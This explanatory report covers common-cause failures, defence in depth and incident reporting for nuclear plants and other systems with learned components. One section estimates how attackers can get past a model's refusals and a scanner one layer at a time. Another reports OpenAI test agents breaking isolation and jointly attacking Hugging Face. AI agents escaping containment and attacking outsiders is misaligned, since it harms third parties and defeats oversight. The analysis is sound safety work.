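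Since 1993 the NRC has treated common-cause failures from hidden design errors in digital systems as beyond-design-basis events. Nobody has shown that each of these failures is rare, and according to the guidance, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely they are. This classification lets applicants analyse the effects of the failures with realistic assumptions. It is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 proposal to sort events by frequency, because applicants have no reliable frequency for an undiscovered programming error.

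In August 2022 the agency's staff asked for a more flexible policy. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk analysis to decide how much protection they need, even if they concluded that they needed no separate automatic backup. The Commission agreed, with edits, in May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gave the staff the new text.

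Applicants must assume that a hidden error affects all copies of a digital system at once, and consider two effects. The system may fail to act when needed, so applicants combine that failure with each event in the safety analysis. At the invented plant, one such case would be a loss of feedwater in which the digital shutdown equipment doesn't drop the rods. The system may also act when it shouldn't, which applicants treat as a separate initiating event. According to the NRC guidance, a system that acts only partly while reporting success can be worse than one that does nothing, because operators take longer to notice the failure. The control-panel light at Three Mile Island misled operators in much the same way.

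For each failure, the applicant must show that the design can reasonably prevent it or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. A *diverse backup*, meaning one that is unlikely to fail from the same cause, is required only when the failure adds significant risk and the applicant can't justify another remedy. The backup may be ordinary equipment if its quality is good enough. It may do a different job that also protects the plant, and it may depend on a person if that person can act in time. Whichever remedy the applicant uses, the control room normally needs independent displays and controls for starting the most important safety functions by hand.

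Of the other remedies, only testing is out of reach for most learned components:

| Remedy | What the applicant must show | Could a learned component use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity inside the system | Each part can do the job alone and has no critical resource in common with the others | Yes, with a conventional system as the other part |
| Testing | Every combination and sequence of inputs gives the right output | Only if the component is tiny |
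| Another technical measure | The measure prevents the failure or limits its effects | Yes, if the measure doesn't rely on the component |
| Tolerable consequences | Releases and damage stay within set limits even if the failure happens | Yes, and the applicant needs no failure rate |
| Low risk | The failure adds little to the frequency of core damage and large releases | Yes, if the applicant assumes that the component always fails |

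The testing requirement is severe even for the small controller with two inputs. Engineers could test its 10,000 input combinations one at a time, but there are 10²⁰ sequences of five combinations, which equals the number of single combinations for the network with 20 sensors.

The remedy based on tolerable consequences sets limits that depend on when the software fails. During an anticipated disturbance, the radiation dose from any release must stay below 10% of the guideline, or 2.5 rem where the guideline is 25 rem, and the reactor's cooling system must stay intact. During a rarer postulated accident, the dose may reach the full guideline, but the containment must hold.

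For the remedy based on low risk, the failure must add less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in 10 million to that of large early releases. An applicant who has no failure rate can set the probability of the software failure to 1. Suppose that software starts the backup pumps in the invented plant, and that operators who have to start them by hand fail once in 100 attempts. Feedwater is lost once in ten years, so the failure would add

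0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

to the frequency of core damage if no other source of water is available. That is 1,000 times the limit. Yet starting the pumps by hand could itself count as the diverse backup, provided that the manual controls bypass the failed software and the applicant shows that operators can use them reliably in time. A reviewer would have to decide whether one failure in 100 is reliable enough.

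The guidance doesn't bind applicants, although part of the policy may get firmer legal backing. In December 2025 the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of the standard, which would require designers to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety system. The 1991 edition in the existing regulations has no such clause.

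### Different models, same mistakes

Three copies of the feedwater network that vote on each command would protect the plant against a broken circuit board, but all three would vote to close the valve if the feedwater were unusually cold.

Using separately written programs for the same task helps less than designers once hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs. On 1,255 of these, at least two programs failed together, far more than independent failures would explain, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

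AI models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, with questions that were mostly harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A designer who picks the two best models available may therefore get a less independent pair than expected.

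These percentages measure how often the two errors match when both models fail, not how often both fail. This matters when a system looks for errors by comparing answers. Such a system can raise an alarm if one model says that a valve is open and another says that it is closed, but not if both make the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. (Zero would mean no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) If all three models have equally large errors, averaging their predictions leaves

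(1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.85

of the original error variance, a common measure of the size of errors. That is a reduction of 15%, compared with 67% for independent errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical correlations between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Part of any such correlation is also unavoidable, because everyone who sensibly gives an event a low probability is wrong together when it happens.

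Polling many models can fail too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 62. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. Ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared failures, but probably not enough to account for so large a difference.

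None of these studies tested controllers, so their figures can't replace the 5% in the earlier calculation. But they do make it unreasonable to assume that two models are independent just because different companies built them. Shared training data is a more direct reason for doubt in a plant, because two networks trained on the same operating records would both lack examples of a failed feedwater heater, however different their designs.

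Under the NRC guidance, diverse parts of a digital system shouldn't share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Applied to learned components, this test would probably rule out two networks trained on the same faulty simulator. It would also raise doubts about a network and a conventional backup if the same AI assistant had written the code for both.

### A simple backup for a learned controller

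A learned component is safer when paired with one that doesn't learn. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller runs the system while it stays within safe limits. A monitor switches control to a simpler, thoroughly verified controller before the system reaches a point from which it can't recover.

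At the invented plant, the limit might depend on the water level. Suppose that the shutdown system drops the rods at 8 metres, that the level falls by at most 5 centimetres a second when the valve closes, and that the backup controller needs 20 seconds to restore the flow. The level could fall by another

0.05 × 20 = 1 metre

after the handover. With 0.3 metres added for sensor errors and delays, the monitor must hand over at 9.3 metres. A similar upper limit would guard against too much water.

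The operator then doesn't need a failure rate for the learned component to argue that it can't drain the steam generator. The argument rests on the monitor, the backup controller, the equipment both depend on, and the figure of 5 centimetres a second, all of which engineers can check with established methods. Simplex requires engineers to know which states the plant can recover from, whereas handing over whenever a sensor reading falls outside the training data requires them to recognise an unfamiliar input.

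The NRC's reviewers might consider an arrangement like this under the policy's allowance for other technical measures. The guidance gives the example of a *watchdog timer*, which puts equipment in a safe state when the software stops responding. A watchdog timer alone would be too weak here, because a network can keep responding on time while sending dangerous commands.

Simplex still relies on what engineers have thought of. A burst pipe could drain the steam generator faster than 5 centimetres a second, and a jammed valve would defeat both controllers, so the plant still needs its shutdown system. The slow swing in flow might stay between the two limits for months unless the monitor also counts valve movements. If the monitor returns control as soon as the level recovers, the learned component may close the valve again, and repeated handovers will make the flow swing. Leaving the backup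 in control until an operator has investigated would prevent this.

### When another layer does harm

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra layers can make a system less safe. He gave three reasons: the layers can add unexpected common-cause failures, people can neglect a duty because they think someone else is doing it, and organisations can respond to better protection by taking more risks.

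An accident at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan illustrates his point about equipment. The designers had added metal safety plates below the core in case fuel melted. In 1966 one came loose, blocked coolant flow and caused some of the fuel to melt. Digital backups can create similar but less dramatic problems. If a backup and the main system both command one valve, a device has to select which command to follow, and both layers then share that device. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers should check these priority arrangements and make sure that safety commands come first.

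Neglect is a particular danger when people check AI output. For example, under the Energy Department's plan for AI-drafted licence applications, the human experts might not look for accidents missing from an application because they assume the reviewing agent has already done so.

Even a good layer can fail to improve safety if operators take more risks because of it. A monitor that catches nine out of ten dangerous commands leaves the plant no safer if the operator responds by installing a component that issues ten times as many. The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise included a proposal to use AI monitoring to justify running closer to the plant's limits, which carries the same danger.

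Sagan's argument is a good reason to weigh the drawbacks of each layer, but not to rely on a single layer, because nothing is left if it fails. His concerns apply more strongly to a second neural network that watches the first than to a plain mechanical stop, which has no software, needs no attention and is hard to mistake for somebody else's responsibility.

### Layers around general-purpose models

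Developers of general-purpose models already use several layers of defence. The model may refuse a request, a scanner may block the request or the answer, account checks may stop a suspicious user, and staff may investigate later. These measures add protection, but it is doubtful that they are independent.

The 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests that Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's jailbreak tests provides a starting point. If a scanner independently missed one harmful request in 100, the share that got past both would be

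0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085,

or fewer than one in 1,000. But a request that disguises its purpose well enough to fool the model may also fool the scanner. If half of those requests got past the scanner too, the share would be 0.0425, or about one in 24. That is 50 times as many, the same factor as in the nuclear example.

Using another model as the scanner may not solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. They were often especially generous to models from their own company. Judging exam answers is different from spotting an attack, but a developer who wants to count a scanner as a separate layer should test it on the requests that got past the model, since its average score is weak evidence of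 how well it handles those.

Unlike tsunamis, attackers also look for weaknesses. Suppose one trick in 20 defeats a model's refusals and one in 100 defeats the scanner. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked would need about 2,000 tries on average to beat both. If error messages show which layer blocked the request, the attacker can work on each separately and needs about 20 + 100 = 120 tries, provided the two tricks still work together. Developers can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks the request, and by closing accounts after far fewer than 120 suspicious attempts.

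The most complete common-cause failure is the loss of the model's weights, which removes almost every layer that the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can run the model without the developer's scanners, account checks or staff, and can retrain it to stop refusing. For a closed model, security around the weights therefore protects all the other safeguards, and a developer shouldn't count those safeguards as protection against theft.

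Some layers outside the developer's control would survive. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is protected against an attack on its control software, whether the attackers used Astra, a stolen copy or no AI at all. This protection is closer to the containment building than anything inside the model. But a developer can't inspect every water company's pumps, so it would struggle to count this protection in its own safety case.

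## Conditions that nobody analysed

Suppose inspectors at the invented plant find that the pipe wall in the last stretch of the feedwater line has lost half its thickness. For two years the learned component has made the flow rise and fall slowly, which has worn away the metal. The backup pumps feed through the same stretch. The engineers accepted this because they assumed that such a thick, well-made pipe would not burst. The reactor is still running normally and nobody is hurt, but a burst there would cut off both the normal supply and the backup.

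A plant is in an *unanalysed condition* when the safety analysis behind its licence doesn't cover the state it is in. People usually notice an accident when it happens, but an unanalysed condition can last for years before anyone finds it.

### What the American rules say

eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires operators of existing reactors to notify the NRC if a plant is "in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report for the same reason. An operator has to decide whether the analysis covers the plant's present state and, if it doesn't, how much less safe the plant is.

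Without the second test, operators would have to report almost constantly. When the Commission wrote the rule in 1983, it noted that a plant may have safety equipment out of service for testing or repair at any time, and that a trivial fault can disable a second, unrelated item. That combination is technically an unanalysed condition, because no analyst examines every possible pair. The Commission wanted reports only if the items work together or the combination significantly reduces safety, and it let operators use engineering judgement.

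The rule gives no number for "significantly". When a commenter complained that the word had no definition, the NRC replied that a set of examples defined it, according to the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000). The current examples are in the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, published in 2024:

| Reportable | Not reportable |
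|---|---|
| Bubbles in the cooling water could stop it carrying heat away from the core | An earlier analysis showed that the bubbles don't matter |
| Bubbles in an instrument line give a false reading that could mislead operators | One measurement varies slightly |
| Fire barriers are missing, so one fire could disable every set of shutdown equipment | A barrier is missing from one set, but another set is protected in a different area |
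| A system that must survive any single failure would not have survived one | A single piece of equipment is out for maintenance |
| Several parts that serve the same safety function are out of service and the function could fail | Unrelated parts are out of service together, with little effect on safety |

In most of these pairs, the reportable case is the one where the plant might not be able to do something essential, such as remove heat. The worn pipe meets this standard because a single burst could stop all the feedwater. Operators don't have to report normal and expected wear, but this wear was unexpected.

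The instrument line example is probably the most relevant to learned components. A network that shows a steady water level while the real level falls would mislead operators just as a bubble in the line would. But none of the examples involves software, so an operator would have to argue by analogy.

In its 2013 guidelines, the NRC also told operators to make the report if they were in doubt. The 2024 text that replaced that part of the guidelines omits this advice. The advice would have been useful for learned components, because an operator who has just seen one behave strangely will usually be unsure how serious the behaviour is.

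Part 53, the newer set of rules, is more precise about which analysis counts. eCFR's *§ 53.1640 Licensee event report system* refers to a plant in a "condition not analyzed under § 53.450". eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* requires that analysis to cover every operating state that could lead to an uncontrolled release. Operators must update it at least every five years. An inspector can therefore check a particular document for the condition.

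This precision could also help an operator who wants to avoid a report. A risk assessment with thousands of sequences might include a burst in the last stretch of pipe and rate it as extremely rare. The operator could then claim that somebody had analysed the worn pipe. But the analysts calculated that rating for a pipe of full thickness, so it is of little use for judging the worn one. It would make more sense to treat a condition as analysed only if the analysis assumed the plant's actual state.

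Until January 2001, operators also had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis and any condition that its operating and emergency procedures didn't cover. The NRC dropped both requirements because it expected its other criteria to catch the serious cases. That was reasonable for pumps and valves, but separate reports of conditions with no procedure might have given good early warning of problems with learned components. Operators who have notified the NRC of an event in progress must still keep it informed of any "plant behavior that is not understood".

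### Three neighbouring ideas

It is easy to confuse an unanalysed condition with a degraded component, a beyond-design-basis event or a hazard that somebody analysed on a wrong assumption. The invented plant could have any of them:

| | What has happened | What the engineers had calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded component | One of the two backup pumps won't start | What happens if one pump fails |
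| Beyond-design-basis event | The valve closes and the control rods stick | How often this should happen, and roughly what follows |
| Wrong assumption | The water level falls twice as fast as expected | What follows from a slower fall |
| Unanalysed condition | The shared pipe has worn thin | Nothing that applies to a thin pipe |

A degraded component works less well than it should, but the analysis allows for its failure. Reactor fuel rods, for example, are known to leak occasionally. The NRC's guidelines describe a plant where staff expected 6 to 12 failed rods but found about 300. Metal debris from a repair had rubbed holes in them. The operator had to report this under a separate criterion for seriously degraded safety barriers.

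Degradation is harder to classify when several parts share the same cause. In another NRC example, a valve stem had cracked three-quarters of the way through because somebody had installed the wrong material years earlier. A similar valve in a different system had the same material. An analysis may cover the failure of either valve alone but not the failure of both together.

Beyond-design-basis events are rare, but someone has considered them. Part 53 requires operators to analyse "very unlikely event sequences", which eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provisions* defines as rare sequences that are not expected in a plant's lifetime. An unanalysed condition, however, may be common. For example, if 100 plants use the same feedwater component, pipes could be wearing thin at all of them.

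The boundary between unanalysed conditions and wrong assumptions is less clear, and the NRC's own examples include cases that are both. Engineers who analyse fires usually assume that the fire barriers are in place. If the barriers are missing, that assumption is wrong and the plant is in an unanalysed condition. The difference matters mostly to reviewers, who can find a wrong assumption by checking the analysis against the plant but have nothing to check for a hazard that nobody considered.

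American rules require operators to report inadequacies in a design or analysis that could have stopped a safety function from working. It therefore helps to ask what the analysis assumed in each case.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had included tsunamis in its analysis of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The original design allowed for a wave of 3.1 metres, based on one that reached a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO later raised the figure to 5.7 metres. Reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea, so TEPCO assumed that the water would never reach their emergency generators, most of which were in basements. The wave of 11 March 2011, about 14 metres high, put roughly 4 metres of water on the site.

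A government panel had concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including the part opposite the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers assumed an earthquake there and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method, and the plant kept running without a higher sea wall.

If the American rule had applied, the plant would arguably have been in an unanalysed condition from 2008. TEPCO had a calculation in which a wave flooded the site, but it had no analysis showing that the reactors would survive. The company considered the calculation too speculative to act on. Japanese courts have disagreed about how seriously the executives should have taken it. A Tokyo court held four of them liable in 2022, but a higher court reversed that decision in 2025.

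The plant was also unprepared for a long loss of power. Japanese safety guidance said that designers didn't need to plan for one, because workers would soon repair either the grid connection or the generators. After the tsunami, several reactors had no power for days, and staff connected car batteries to the instruments to find out what was happening inside. Hardly anyone had analysed this condition, although TEPCO had analysed the tsunami itself, using the wrong height.

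### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had analysed the failure that led to two crashes of its 737 MAX. Software called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. It therefore classed the failure as "major" in normal flight. A system that relied on one sensor could meet the standard for major failures, but not the standard for catastrophic ones, which no single fault is allowed to cause.

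MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. In four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

and it would reach its limit after a little over nine. US congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. If they had not fully undone one push, the next added to it.

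The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real aircraft, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings. As at Three Mile Island, the analysis had left out how the failure would look to the people who had to respond.

Boeing's assumption wasn't absurd. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. But the safety argument needed nearly every crew to succeed. If the sensor failed once in 100,000 hours and nine crews in ten responded correctly, the frequency of a crash would be

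0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per hour,

or 1,000 times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. This was a failure analysed on a wrong assumption, and a reviewer could have found the mistake by asking for a test with the sensor fault included.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

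Pulling over was the car's intended safe state after some collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software mistakenly concluded that something had hit the car from the side, so the car began to pull over. The design wrongly assumed that the software would identify the type of collision and that a short drive to the kerb would do no harm.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise later estimated that this type of error could cause a serious injury once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without anyone at the wheel. Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below even one in 10 million miles.

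The road case is closer to an unanalysed condition than the air case, because the design seems to have had no response for a person trapped under the car. Yet the situation isn't hard to imagine, and most human drivers would know not to move. Designers could have covered it, without predicting how the person got there, with a simple rule that the car stays where it is after any serious collision until someone has checked around and beneath it. The car would sometimes block traffic, but that is usually much less dangerous than driving over someone.

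At meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise's staff described the collision but didn't mention the dragging. They intended to let officials see it in a video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the company's leaders had known about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them.

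The missing part of the story mattered most for safety. A careful human driver might also have hit a woman who landed in front of the car, so an official who heard only about the first impact could reasonably have thought the car had no new fault.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. The following year it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

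### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of *agents*, AI models connected to software that lets them take actions. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*, which draws on reporting by Politico, this was the first known case of an AI model successfully carrying out a cyberattack without human instructions. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack.

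The agents were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had not enabled internet access for the agents or communication between them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. On that assumption, the worst result was whatever a single agent could do inside its own test. If 1,200 isolated agents each had an independent 1% chance of trying to attack an outside company, about 12 would try, and none could help another. But METR and Redwood found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone.

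Even in isolation, the agents wouldn't have been fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to respond similarly to the same situation, like the three identical feedwater networks that all vote to close the valve. If something in the test made one agent more likely to misbehave, it would probably have had the same effect on many others.

This case also combines a known hazard with a less familiar one. Developers isolate agents because they know that an agent might do harm outside a test. OpenAI's isolation failed, and engineers can analyse the failure of a protective layer by assuming that the layer isn't there. A large group of agents acting together against an outsider is much harder to analyse, since engineers can learn little about it from tests of one agent. Adevărul also reports that OpenAI's engineers took several days to realise that their own agents were responsible.

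OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. Any developer who now runs a large test of this kind has to treat agents acting together as a known hazard. But OpenAI and the company its agents attacked did no joint analysis, and two systems from different companies can also interact without either one breaking out of containment.

### Two systems approved separately

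Suppose the pipe at the invented plant is new again and the feedwater component works as its designers intended. The local grid company installs its own learned controller, which sends power plants requests for more or less electricity. The grid company tested the controller with plants that had conventional controls. The plant's operator tested the feedwater component with requests from human dispatchers. Both systems passed, and each has its own approval.

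Now connect them. When the plant's output drops by 1%, the grid controller asks for 1.5% more. When the plant receives a request for 1% more, its output rises by 0.8%. Each response arrives late, after the output has already begun to recover, so it starts a new swing in the other direction. The size of each swing compared with the last is

1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

Each swing in the flow is 20% larger than the last, so after 13 swings the disturbance is more than ten times its original size. Limits on how fast the two systems may act eventually stop the growth. The flow keeps swinging, always below the level that would trigger a shutdown, until the pipe wears thin and bursts. Bursts in thinned water pipes have killed workers at real plants in the United States and Japan.

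Neither approval test could have revealed this. If a plant with conventional controls responds with 0.5% for each 1%, the grid controller's test gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the swings die away. If human dispatchers also respond with 0.5%, the feedwater component's test gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the swings die away even faster. Investigators who examined either system alone would find that it behaved as approved.

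The plant's operator is the obvious candidate to have analysed the combination, because it holds the licence, has to consider external events that challenge its control systems, and has records that would show the swing. But it can't inspect the grid company's software or know when the company plans to retrain it. The grid company could have foreseen that plants would react to its requests, but it may never have heard of the feedwater component.

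It would be better to put the duty on whichever company makes a change than on whichever connects second, and to require the other company to share enough data on how its system responds. The first company's analysis was correct when it was written, which is a reason to make the second responsible, but that rule stops working once somebody retrains one of the systems. Companies might resist sharing data, as Waymo did when it withheld figures on its stalled cars as trade secrets.

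Present rules only partly cover this case. Once the plant's operator found the thin pipe, it would have to report an unanalysed condition. The NRC could then order changes at the plant, but it doesn't regulate the grid company's software. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other systems. That might lead each developer to consider the other's system, but it doesn't clearly require either to test the two together.

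Aviation has the best approach to interactions between systems within a single machine. The American rule on aircraft systems requires the manufacturer to consider those systems both separately and in relation to one another, so one company is responsible for the combination. For interactions between aircraft, regulators have standardised collision-avoidance equipment so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

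Even coordinated collision-avoidance equipment once failed to prevent a crash because of a third party. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their equipment was signalling them to climb. They followed the controller and collided with another aircraft that was also descending, killing 71 people. The designers had coordinated the two aircraft's units well, but the rules had not made clear enough whether pilots should follow the equipment or the controller. Pilots must now normally follow the equipment.

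Regulators could also limit how strongly each system may respond. If the grid controller and the feedwater component could each respond to a 1% change with a change of at most 0.9%, the ratio for the pair would be at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the swings would shrink and nobody would need to test that pair. This would avoid a lot of testing, because 20 connected systems form 190 pairs, and retraining one system would mean retesting 19 pairs. The limit would have to be stricter if many systems reacted to the same signal at once, since their responses would add up.

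Somebody with authority over both systems would have to set the limit. Grid operators could probably do it, because they already set technical conditions for the power plants that connect to the grid. It is less clear who would do it for two American robotaxi companies, since each certifies its own cars. Their cars could meet at a junction where the traffic lights are out and each wait for the other to go first. If this delayed an ambulance, an investigator might find that both cars had followed the traffic rules.

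## Who must report an unanalysed condition, and how fast

Suppose an engineer at the invented plant studies old records and notices that the feedwater component and the grid company's controller have been pushing each other into ever larger swings. The pipe is still thick, and the swings have harmed nobody. Operators of other plants with the same component would want to know. Whether the engineer's company has to tell anyone depends on what triggers the legal duty to report.

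Many laws require a report when harm occurs, such as a crash or an injury, while others require one when someone discovers that a system is less safe than its approval assumed. A duty that starts with harm is easier to apply, because people rarely dispute that a crash happened, but it gives no warning before the first accident.

Suppose that 100 plants use the component and that the swings give each plant a 1 in 500 chance of a burst pipe every year. Across all the plants that makes

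100 × 1/500 = 0.2 bursts per year,

so the first burst would come after about five years on average. If one plant finds the swings in the first year and has to report them, the other 99 can probably check their own records years before any pipe bursts. If only harm counts, they may learn about the problem from the burst.

A reporting duty that starts with a discovery doesn't cover hazards that nobody finds, and somebody has to judge whether a discovery is serious enough to report. In 2000, reactor operators asked the NRC to limit one reporting duty to conditions that were actually preventing equipment from doing its safety job. The NRC kept the words "could have prevented", so an operator must report a shutdown system that would have failed in an accident, even if there was no accident.

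### How the nuclear duty works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three deadlines for calling the NRC's operations centre. Operators have one hour after declaring an emergency, four hours for events such as a shutdown that the operating rules require, and eight hours for an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety. The NRC chose eight hours for events that might need a response, such as a special inspection, within about a day. After the first call, the operator must immediately report the results of any further evaluation and keep a line open if the NRC asks.

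A written report follows within 60 days of discovery. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires it to explain what happened, how the operator found out, what other equipment could have done the same job, and what the operator will change. It must also mention similar events at the plant and give the model number of each failed part. A model number would be of little use for a learned component that has been retrained, because investigators would need to know which version was running and what data its developers had used. The report's content matters as much as its deadline. Cruise met regulators the day after its 2023 collision but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

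The regulation counts the eight hours for reporting a condition from its "occurrence", which makes little sense for a condition that began two years before anyone noticed it. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* therefore count from discovery. If the operator can't readily tell whether a condition is serious enough to report, the eight hours start when the operator completes an evaluation showing that it is.

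Suppose inspectors find the thin pipe on 1 March, and engineers need three weeks to work out whether it could burst. At noon on 22 March, they conclude that it could. The call is due by 8 pm that day and the written report by 21 May. The NRC's headquarters might hear nothing for the first three weeks. The guidelines say the effort put into an evaluation should match the possible danger, but they set no time limit.

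Waiting for an evaluation before reporting is reasonable for a pipe, because engineers have standard ways to calculate its strength. An evaluation of a neural network's odd behaviour could go on for months without a clear answer. A fixed limit, such as a provisional report after a week if the evaluation is still open, would prevent the operator from delaying the report indefinitely.

Operators must also report conditions that have already ended, but only if they occurred within three years of discovery. The NRC chose three years because it tracks plant performance over that period, and rejected the industry's preference for two. If a plant replaced its feedwater component four years ago and now discovers from old records that the component had a dangerous flaw, these rules may not require it to report the flaw, even if other plants still run the same version.

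Part 53 has the same eight-hour and 60-day deadlines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* also let operators send the eight-hour notice by other means if the NRC confirms receipt. But Part 53 has no separate eight-hour duty to report conditions that could have prevented a safety function. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* for Part 53 requires only a 60-day report for those. The duty to report a condition outside the analysis therefore matters more for a new type of reactor, because it may be the only one that brings a hidden weakness to the NRC's attention within a day.

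### Other machines and AI models

The other regimes differ most in whether harm must occur before a report is required. The last column of this table shows whether each would cover a dangerous interaction, like the one between the two controllers, that somebody found before it hurt anyone.

| Regime | What starts the duty | Recipient and deadline | Publicity | Covers the harmless discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
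| US reactors, older rules | Discovery of an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | NRC: 8 hours, then a written report within 60 days | NRC usually posts the notice by the next business day | Yes, if the effect on safety is significant |
| US reactors, Part 53 | Discovery of a condition outside the required analysis, with the same test of significance | NRC: 8 hours, then 60 days | Probably the same | Yes, on the same terms |
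| Aircraft makers, 14 CFR 21.3 | A failure, malfunction or defect that has caused or could cause a listed danger, such as a fire | FAA: 24 hours after the maker determines this, with extra time at weekends | No general duty to publish | Probably, if the interaction counts as a defect |
| Automated cars, NHTSA's standing order as amended in June 2025 | A crash | NHTSA: 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for many lesser ones | NHTSA publishes the data but withholds some details | No |
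| Medical devices, 21 CFR 803 | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | Food and Drug Administration (FDA): 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action | Public database | Possibly, if it counts as a malfunction |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | National authority: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish | No |
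| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office: 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | No general duty to publish | Not as an incident, but the developer may have to update its safety report |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days after discovery. A suitable authority: 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary | No, unless it involves such deception |
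| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | New state AI office: 72 hours | Annual report | No, with a similar exception |

Aviation comes closest to the nuclear approach. A manufacturer must report a defect that *could* cause one of the listed dangers, such as a fire, even if it hasn't yet done so. But the duty covers only the manufacturer's own products. If two aircraft from different makers interacted dangerously while each worked as designed, each maker could argue that its product had no defect.

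American carmakers have a second duty that the table leaves out. Under 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, even if no one has crashed. Recalls such as Waymo's in June 2026 begin with such a notice. The two robotaxis that wait for each other at a dark junction would probably trigger neither duty, because there is no crash and neither company is likely to conclude that its own car is defective.

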